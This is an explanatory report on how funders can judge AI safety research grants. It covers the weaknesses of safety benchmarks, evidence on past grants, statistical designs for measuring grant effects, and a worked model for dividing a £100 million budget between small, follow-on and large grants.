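| Discrim-Eval | Fair treatment of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

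Models' TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of about 81 per cent with their general capability, about the same as the correlation between American students' mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two rival university entrance exams. A company could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when people present such gains as progress on safety. On benchmarks where the correlation is negative, more capable models did worse, so an improvement is more likely to come from deliberate work.

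A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because the correlation describes differences between models. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which rewards a model for being right and for having confidence that matches how often it is right. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, but it can still show which of two techniques makes one model's confidence more realistic. A funder should therefore ask grantees to test the same model with and without their method.

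Later studies found that safety benchmarks have other faults. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that claim to test the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, correlated more closely with models' reasoning ability than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of about 210 benchmarks, found that only 38 per cent based their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Sixty-eight per cent tested the model on a single isolated message, which is not how people use AI agents.

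A model can score well on some safety benchmarks without being able to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined one such benchmark, R-Judge, in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. Its headline score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. On R-Judge π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

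Wang and colleagues also tested 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that wrongly called 96 per cent of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe, was the safest by that measure. A model that tries a harmful task and fails gets the same credit on AgentHarm as one that refuses, so a weak model can look safe because it is unable to do the task.

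*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that the AI systems researchers use to judge whether attacks on a model succeeded can overstate the success rate three- or fourfold. A grantee who switched to an accurate judge halfway through a project could appear to have cut successful attacks by two thirds without changing the model.

### Measures that are harder to inflate

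Adoption is better evidence than a benchmark score, because a developer who uses a method has decided that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. But companies most readily adopt methods that improve their products, as they did with training on human feedback. Adoption is more informative when the method burdens the company, as a test that delays a release does, or when a regulator starts to require it.

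Independent testing guards against grantees fooling themselves. For example, Wang and colleagues found that among their first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. When they tested 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, so a funder who had paid only for the first stage would have received a false finding. They then repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18, and a quarter of the draws showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

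Some funders pay for such tests from the start. One call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page had separate tracks for "blue teams", who build and verify critical software, and a "red team", who attack it. The model for this is HACMS, an American defence programme that used mathematical proofs to remove exploitable bugs from software. One component, the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks while running on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, but few alignment methods allow such a clear test.

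A funder can use milestones fixed in advance to check whether grantees did the work, but the work may no longer matter. ARIA had planned to pay a team £18 million to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities the team was meant to create. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed and later moved the money to other parts of the programme. Otherwise, the winning team could have met every milestone and produced something nobody needed. A portfolio with no cancelled projects may therefore be a worse sign than one with a few.

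Experts can also look back after several years, when it is clearer which results mattered. Funders seldom wait that long. A review of 107 evaluations of research and innovation programmes for the UK government found that most studies of impact took place just after the funding ended.

### People who stay in the field

Funders who pay for training often count how many trainees go on to work in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* repeats a claim by MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The figure is encouraging, but it depends on which alumni respond and what counts as AI safety.

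MATS received 123 replies to a survey of its alumni in 2025 and broke down 106 of them by cohort. The breakdown implies that about 95 per cent worked for an AI safety organisation, but the survey's summary gives a range from 50 to over 80 per cent. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. It has now trained 446 people, so perhaps a third of those eligible replied. If so, and if 95 per cent of those who replied work in the field, the true share among eligible alumni could be anywhere from 32 to 98 per cent.

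Even if fellows stay in the field, they might have done so without the fellowship. In an earlier MATS survey of alumni, 10 per cent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said by one to six months, and 8 per cent said it had made their publication's quality "much higher". In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research skills, while a stronger résumé, professional contacts and a mentor's reference received 75 mentions in total. Those benefits help an individual win a job, but the field gains little if the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

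### What happened to past safety grants

Published evaluations of AI safety grants are rare. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) assessed 23 grants, worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them. Some were for research and others for related work, such as videos about AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, then judged whether the results had met expectations. Sempere left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

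| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, which is closer to the 41 per cent of the money that went to those eleven grants. If all six unclear cases had succeeded, the rate by number would be 74 per cent. This is plausible, because Sempere followed up some grantees who had left little trace online and found that they had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. Even if no cases were unclear, with only 23 grants, a fund with a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 70 per cent could easily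 have produced this result.

The ratings also depend on what the evaluator expected. A modest project that does what it promised counts as a success, while an ambitious one that achieves more may count as a disappointment. Sempere found that the average audience for the alignment videos, funded by a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and estimated a cost of 7 cents a view. The grant was meant to turn viewers into researchers or donors, but it remained unknown whether any had done so.

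Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better. This is slight evidence for funding people with a record, though such people are also easier to find in an online search. Sempere gave a grant-by-grant version to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish it, since a speculative bad review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Other funders face the same problem and could avoid it by publishing totals and keeping individual judgements private.

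When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving checked its forecasts of how its grants would turn out. According to a blog summary quoted in Scene Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, the forecasts were very well calibrated but only somewhat more accurate than chance. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 40 per cent of the grants given a 40 per cent chance succeed. Someone who gives every grant a 40 per cent chance can meet that standard without any idea which will succeed, as long as about 40 per cent do. If the summary is right, Coefficient's staff predicted how often their grants would fail much better than they predicted which ones would. That would be a reason for caution about very large bets, although the forecasts covered many causes besides AI safety.

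### Estimating what a grant caused

A grantee's success is evidence for the grant only if the grantee would have done less without it. The Alignment Project offers an obvious comparison, between its 60 funded projects and the 41 that reached the shortlist but won nothing. Statisticians measure such differences in standard deviations, a unit for how widely outcomes vary from project to project. If a funder accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference it can reliably find is

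(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57 standard deviations.

With an effect that large, a randomly chosen funded project would beat a randomly chosen unfunded one about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the grants had no effect. The table shows how many projects a funder would need to detect smaller effects, and what the funded half would cost at the Alignment Project's average award of £450,000.

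| True effect, in standard deviations | Projects in each group | Cost of the funded group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | £28m |
| 0.3 | 175 | £79m |
| 0.2 | 393 | £177m |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | £707m |

The smallest detectable difference in true quality is larger in practice, because the calculation assumes that each project's success can be measured exactly. If three experts rated every project and their average had a reliability of 0.61, as in the NIH applications that Erosheva and colleagues studied, the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.57 to about 0.73.

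Heavy-tailed outcomes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that three of the 101 projects eventually produce an important result. Even if the grants made no difference, there would be about a one-in-five chance that all three had funding. If a grant quadrupled a project's chance of an important result, from 1 to 4 per cent, a funder would still need more than 400 projects with grants and more than 400 without to detect the effect reliably. Comparing typical projects takes fewer, but it ignores these rare successes.

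The two groups also differed before the money arrived, since reviewers presumably chose the better proposals. If scores explained 1 per cent of the variation in later results, as Fang and colleagues found at the NIH, selection alone would create a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Comparing only projects just above and just below the funding cut-off reduces this bias, but with 20 projects on each side, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.89 standard deviations. There may not be a single cut-off, because UK AISI let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria.

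Rejected teams may also find money elsewhere, since philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing so fast. If half of them did, and the grants raised results by 0.6 standard deviations, funded and rejected teams would differ by only 0.3, and the funder would need four times as many projects to detect the effect. The 41 unsuccessful teams had already spent up to four weeks improving their plans with one of the institute's researchers, so comparing them with the winners would measure the value of the money but not of that help.

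UK AISI could ask the 41 teams whether they went ahead without a grant. If 30 of them did, the grants probably changed little for similar winners. If only five did, the money was decisive. Forty-one honest answers are enough to tell those two cases apart, however breakthroughs are distributed. The institute already has a reason to ask, because it says it wants Challenge Fund proposals for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The answers wouldn't show whether the research was any good, but a funder can find out sooner whether a grant made the work happen.

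#### Bigger samples

A funder can detect smaller differences in statistical comparisons by adjusting for each team's earlier record or combining several rounds. If teams' earlier records had a correlation of 0.7 with their later results, adjusting for them would cut the Alignment Project's smallest detectable difference from 0.57 to about 0.41. Combining five rounds of the same size would cut it to 0.25 without adjustment, but there has been only one round.

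The Long-Term Future Fund may hold better data. Its payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues covers 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, half of the applications the fund considered after removing the obviously unsuitable ones. By comparing them with the roughly 327 rejected applicants, a researcher could detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The fund also knows which decisions were close, since in *The Grant Decision Boundary* it listed fictionalised versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected. Outsiders can't trace the real applicants from these versions, and the fund is closing, so this study depends on someone keeping the real records and on the applicants agreeing to take part.

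MATS could run a similar study every year. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Mentors rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. MATS could compare each mentor's lowest-ranked applicant who received an offer with the highest-ranked applicant who never did. That would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of selecting strong applicants.

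#### Randomising on purpose

Drawing lots among close proposals makes the comparison fairer, but small samples are still a problem. If UK AISI had drawn lots among 30 borderline proposals for 15 places, it could have detected only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Ten such rounds would lower this threshold to about 0.32 standard deviations, and several funders could reach it sooner by running their draws the same way and pooling the results.

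Lotteries and near-miss comparisons cover only borderline applicants. The two-track experiment that the Good Science Project proposed for the NIH comes closer to testing concentration against spreading. In an AI safety version, a funder might divide its acceptable proposals at random into two pools and give each pool £10 million. Staff would make ten awards of £1 million from one pool and forty of £250,000 from the other. Years later, experts who didn't know which pool a project came from would judge what each £10 million had produced.

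This design tests the whole policy, including any harm from giving projects too little money or from backing the wrong ten people. But each round yields only one comparison between two portfolios, and a single breakthrough could decide it, so the funder would have to repeat it many times. A simpler version would randomly assign one of two sizes to approved proposals that could work at either. With 30 projects at each size, it could detect only differences of about 0.72 standard deviations or more, so it could rule out only a very large advantage for either size.

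No single safety funder is likely to have enough grants to measure precisely how grant size affects results. Manifund published 2025 totals and grant counts for five funders, which made 511 grants between them. If all five had assigned grant sizes at random, they could together have detected a difference as small as about 0.25 standard deviations. This assumes that their grants are similar enough to compare, which is doubtful when some pay for conferences and others for laboratories.

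### What funders have promised to measure

UK AISI has committed mainly to checking that projects deliver. Besides the monthly milestone reports, each Alignment Project grantee must submit a final report on findings and outcomes, and the institute's Alignment Project team decides whether the project has met its agreed outcomes. The institute had a panel assess the full proposals independently of the staff who had advised applicants, but its guidance does not require similar independence for assessing final reports. Nor does the guidance commit the institute to publishing those reports or following up rejected applicants. Challenge Fund grantees must also report against financial and other performance measures.

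ARIA (2025) wants to judge its success by "the lives transformed by ARIA's work", which nobody could measure for a programme that ends in 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets a narrower test for that programme, which is whether it produces working demonstrations on important systems and the tools that make them possible. Ammann expects real users to be able to compare the demonstrations with existing methods. The tools will be open-source or permissively licensed by default, so outsiders can also see whether other people build on them. But Ammann thinks the most important uses will come after the programme ends, so ARIA would have to check again in the 2030s to find out whether they did.

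Philanthropies vary more in what they disclose. The Long-Term Future Fund published reports on most of its grants, although 52 of the 327 grantees asked it not to. Coefficient's public database leaves out some of its largest grants, including the one to Resolution. Nobody else received anything like Resolution's $160 million, so no comparison group could show what it achieved. The best available check is for Coefficient to write down in advance what it expects by a given date and what result would make it stop funding, then have outsiders compare the results with the forecast. The published conditions on the last $52 million don't require any particular research result.

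## The case for a mixed portfolio, with a worked budget

Many people who study research funding want funders to make both large and small grants. The Good Science Project opposed the NIH's proposed cap on grants per researcher partly because biomedical research doesn't need "one uniform rule for how everyone has to work". Even if small teams have bolder ideas, somebody has to do the slower work of making those ideas useful. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, but Howard Florey and others spent years running clinical trials and working out how to manufacture it.

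Azoulay and Li want grant programmes to vary in subject, time horizon, tolerance for risk and the kinds of people who choose the winners, as well as in size. They cite Alzheimer's research as a warning. For many years the NIH mainly funded work on the theory that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid kills brain cells, but drug candidates that target amyloid have repeatedly failed.

Coefficient Giving takes a similar position because of how it thinks about risk. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. It valued a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. It was also willing to back work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. This approach concerns risk rather than grant size, so it also applies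 to long shots as small as a £50,000 grant to test a strange idea.

The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Coefficient now suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer safer grants. It still funds organisations with proven records and individuals with speculative ideas. Its successes include large grants, starting in 2017, to the protein design laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its disappointments include research on genetically altering mosquitoes to stop malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

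None of these funders and researchers explains how much money each kind of grant should get. A funder willing to put numbers on its beliefs can use a simple model to calculate the amounts.

### Dividing money between two groups

Suppose a group of quality *q* turns *x* million pounds into *q* × *x*ᵇ useful results, where the elasticity *b* is below one. A funder gets the most from a fixed budget when the last pound given to each group adds the same number of results. The last pound adds results at a rate of *bqx*ᵇ⁻¹ per million pounds. These rates are equal across groups when each group's share of the budget is proportional to its quality raised to the power 1/(1 − *b*).

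If *b* is 0.5, that power is 2, so a group twice as good as another should get four times as much money. The table shows what two groups would produce from £5 million, depending on how the funder divides it.

| Money for each group | Qualities 2 and 1 | Both 1.5 | Qualities 2 and 1, with a £3m minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4m and £1m | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| £2.5m each | 4.74 | 4.74 | 0 |
| £5m and nothing | 4.47 | 3.35 | 4.47 |

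If the funder has ranked the groups correctly, the 4:1 split is best, but an equal split produces only about 5 per cent fewer results. If the groups are equally good, the equal split is best, and giving everything to one group produces almost 30 per cent fewer. A funder who thinks the two cases are equally likely should treat the qualities as 1.75 and 1.25 and divide the money roughly 2:1. That split produces 4.81 results on average, slightly more than the 4:1 or equal split.

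The best split depends heavily on the elasticity, *b*. For groups of quality 2 and 1, it is about 2.5:1 if *b* is 0.25, 16:1 if *b* is 0.75, and more than 1,000:1 if *b* is 0.9. Published estimates of *b* for other sciences range from below 0.1 to above 1, so two funders who agree on which group is better could still reasonably divide the money very differently.

The last column adds a minimum workable grant of £3 million, below which a group produces nothing. The equal split now fails because neither group gets the minimum, and the 4:1 split wastes £1 million. The best choice is to give everything to the better group, which was the worst choice without the minimum. With £6 million, the funder could give each group £3 million and get 5.2 results, compared with 4.9 from the better group alone. A fairly small change in the budget or in the cost of the work can therefore determine whether to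 concentrate the money.

### An illustrative £100 million

Consider a funder with £100 million to spend on AI safety research over about four years. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Use | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Small open grants | £30m | 120 teams, £250,000 each |
| Follow-on grants | £20m | 20 of those teams, £1m more each |
| Costly projects | £30m | 3 projects, £10m each |
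| In-house work | £15m | 30 staff for two years, at £250,000 a year each with computing |
| Evaluation | £5m | A small research unit and outside reviewers |

The budget spreads money across 120 teams but gives more than half of it to 23 recipients (the 20 teams that win follow-on grants and the three costly projects). It also lets the funder use different selection rules for small and large grants. Azoulay and Li describe a survey of venture capital firms, which often invest in a very young company if a single partner champions it but more often require a majority or consensus for a mature one. A safety funder could likewise award a team £250,000 on one reviewer's enthusiastic support but require broad agreement before spending £10 million.

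The small grants leave the topic open because funders may not know what to ask for. The US Air Force ran some competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft, and others in which firms could propose anything they thought the service needed. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. Howell summarises the results in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

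#### Paying in stages

Funding in stages lets a funder learn about a team before committing much money to it. Its value depends on how accurately the funder can choose among the teams later. Suppose 20 of the 120 teams are strong, meaning they produce three times as much as the others from the same money, and *b* is 0.5. The funder can't identify the strong teams at first, but after seeing early results it gives 15 of the 20 follow-on grants to strong teams. The £50 million then produces about 7 per cent more than if the funder had given every team £417,000 at the start.

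Staging beats the equal split only if at least nine of the 20 follow-on grants go to strong teams. Random selection would pick three or four. A panel should do better once it has seen a team's results, but nobody has measured how much better in AI safety.

Small changes in these assumptions greatly alter the best division of the £50 million. The next table shows that division when one assumption changes at a time.

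| Assumption | First grants | Follow-on grants |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £30m | £20m |
| All 20 follow-on grants go to strong teams | £21m | £29m |
| Only 10 go to strong teams | £39m | £11m |
| Strong teams are five times as productive | £19m | £31m |
| Strong teams are twice as productive | £39m | £11m |
| Elasticity is 0.25 | £38m | £12m |
| Elasticity is 0.75 | £9m | £41m |

In the last row, the first grants shrink to about £79,000 each, enough to pay a theorist for a while but not a team that tests AI agents. If every first project needed £400,000, the £30 million would cover only 75 teams, and the funder could expect to find 12 or 13 strong ones instead of 20.

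The American government has long funded small firms in stages through its Small Business Innovation Research programme. By law, a firm can now win up to $305,000 in the first phase and $2 million in the second, according to Cohen et al. (2026). *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared winning and losing applicants to the Department of Energy's version of the programme. A first-phase award, typically about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, but second-phase awards of about $1 million had almost no measurable effect.

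Part of the problem was that almost 40 per cent of first-phase winners did not seek the second award, and these were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital. The programme didn't let firms change their business strategy or let investors own more than half of a firm. Research groups aren't small firms, but the best teams may likewise find money elsewhere instead of seeking the £20 million in follow-on grants. Those grants should therefore come with few conditions and leave teams free to change their plans.

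*Fostering breakthrough technologies* (2015) adds a model in which funders can re-evaluate projects after they start, and the best policy depends on the funder's aim. Funders who want as many exceptional projects as possible should start a large number and drop most, while those who want the highest total value should choose fewer projects and support them for longer. The two aims conflict most when early judgements are poor but quickly improve. This may well describe research on AI models, where a few months of experiments can reveal a lot.

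#### Costly projects, staff and evaluation

The argument for £10 million projects is that some work, such as training a new model designed to be safe, can't be done for less. The allocation rule alone wouldn't justify them, because with an elasticity of 0.5, a grant 40 times the size of another is right only if the recipient is more than six times as productive.

The £10 million for one costly project could instead be added to the £50 million for small and follow-on grants. That would raise the output from those grants by about a tenth if the money went to the same 120 teams, or by about a fifth if the funder could find enough new teams that were just as good. A costly project with a one-in-five chance of success is therefore the better use of the money only if its success would be worth at least half of what the 120 teams produce together, or all of it if enough equally good new teams are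 available. Some projects might pass this test. If none does, the £30 million should go to the smaller grants.

The right amount to spend on in-house work depends on what already exists. A British philanthropy could reasonably spend nothing on it, because the government has just promised UK AISI £120 million. In a country without such an institute, £15 million may not be enough to attract good engineers and persuade companies to share their models.

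Evaluation also takes money that could go to grants. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that each big American science agency set up a unit of five to ten researchers who can run randomised experiments on how it awards grants. Suppose such a unit raises the number of follow-on grants that go to strong teams from 10 to 15. The £50 million would then produce about 5 per cent more, almost exactly what the funder would gain by adding the unit's £5 million to the grants. The unit would therefore only break even in one round, but it would be worth more than the extra grants if its lessons improved later rounds or other funders used them.

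Randomising the size of the first grants would cost almost nothing. The funder could choose 60 of the 120 teams at random to receive £150,000 each and give the rest £350,000 each, keeping the total at £30 million. Funders rarely run such experiments, perhaps partly because, as Azoulay and Li suggest, officials fear that honest findings will give politicians an excuse to cut the budget. Azoulay (2023) proposes four randomised trials for the NIH, all aimed at getting its reviewers to penalise risky research less.

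### What governments and philanthropies can each do better

Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropists have less money than governments but more freedom, since they don't have to justify their choices to voters. In AI safety, philanthropists often have more money too, although governments could spend far more than any philanthropist if they chose to. Government budgets also depend less directly on the share prices of AI companies.

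Governments also have more legitimacy. They can require companies to share data, and the public may trust a public institute more than an evaluator funded by donations from AI wealth. Public money can also keep results open. Howell and colleagues found that researchers at 22 American universities whose federal funding fell published less but were twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, partly because companies replaced the government as funders and wanted to own the results.

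The main advantages of philanthropies are speed and a willingness to support unpopular work. Coefficient has approved at least one grant three days after receiving the proposal. Azoulay and Li cite a study of George Soros's grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, when public support had almost disappeared. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and encouraged recipients to stay in science. Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment wanted nothing to do with it. A philanthropist could similarly fund research that criticises a government's AI policy or exposes dangers in the products of a company the government wants to promote.

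Government funders can be almost as fast as foundations. Under its 2025 rules, UK AISI planned to answer a first application to its Challenge Fund within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for the full proposal, and decide within another four. That totals eight to ten weeks, compared with at most eight for the Astralis Foundation's call for policy work. But governments can also change their plans suddenly, as happened when the Alignment Project's second round didn't open.

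If a government and a group of philanthropies shared the £100 million, the philanthropies could pay for most of the small grants, and the government could pay for in-house work and costly equipment that many teams share. Both should offer follow-on grants, so that a team misjudged by one can apply to the other. These roles are partly reversed at the moment, since Coefficient is making the large bet on Resolution and UK AISI is running the open competition for smaller grants.

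### Objections to mixing and staging

Staging can push researchers towards quick, safe results. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015. These grants resemble staged funding because researchers can apply to renew them. The paper measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

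| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest grants, compared with the least risky |
|---|---|
| Papers that were either hits or failures | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruptive papers | 11.1 points lower |
| A move away from the researcher's earlier work | 6.9 points lower |
| Work unlike that of others in the field | 4.0 points lower |

The penalty was larger for new investigators and in newer areas of research, which describes much of AI safety. Some caution makes sense, because many risky projects fail for good reasons. But when the NIH did renew a risky grant, patents cited its later papers more often than those from safer grants, which suggests reviewers were too cautious. The study can't prove that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates, and one of its measures uses the disputed disruption index.

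Researchers may also choose safer projects in advance. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that scientists use the R21, the NIH's small exploratory grant, to prepare for a full-sized one, which gives them a strong incentive to publish quickly. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants. Larger and longer grants made them care slightly less about speed, but longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. Few people in AI safety have tenure, so adding a year to each grant probably wouldn't be enough alone to remove this pressure.

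The Howard Hughes Medical Institute reduces the pressure by being lenient at the first renewal, when it mainly asks whether scientists have used their freedom to try new directions. A safety funder could do the same and reward a team for showing convincingly that a promising method doesn't work. It could also reserve four of the 20 follow-on grants for teams that have no results yet but have persuaded one reviewer. Even if those four choices were no better than random, the staged grants in the example would produce about 5 per cent more than an equal split.

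Franzoni and Veugelers add that staged funding suits projects that can start small and have clear milestones, which they consider the exception in the natural sciences. Experiments on small AI models often qualify, but a mathematician trying to prove something about systems that don't exist yet may have nothing to show for three years, and so needs one longer grant.

A failed grant can also do harm beyond the money lost. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post about applying venture capital ideas to charity, objects that a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, while a bad grant can do further damage, for example by intensifying competition between AI companies. Suppose a grant has a 10 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 5 per cent chance of doing 150 units of harm. Its expected value is 2.5 units, but a funder who counted only the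 successes would put it at 10 and approve too many such grants.

A mixed portfolio can also be a way to avoid choosing. A funder may have five budget lines because nobody wanted to disappoint any of five groups, and each line's recipients will defend it. In 1937 Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation complained that small project grants would turn the foundation into "a huge dispensary of chicken feed". When projects have a high minimum cost, a compromise can be the worst option, as in the example with a £3 million minimum, where an equal split produced nothing.

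A funder can guard against this by writing down the belief behind each budget line and the result that would lead it to close that line. In the £100 million budget, the funder would stop making follow-on grants if outside experts later judged that fewer than nine of the 20 had gone to strong teams. It would cancel a £10 million project if a cheaper team matched its results. Closing a line will still be hard, because the people who depend on it will have good arguments for funding it for another year.
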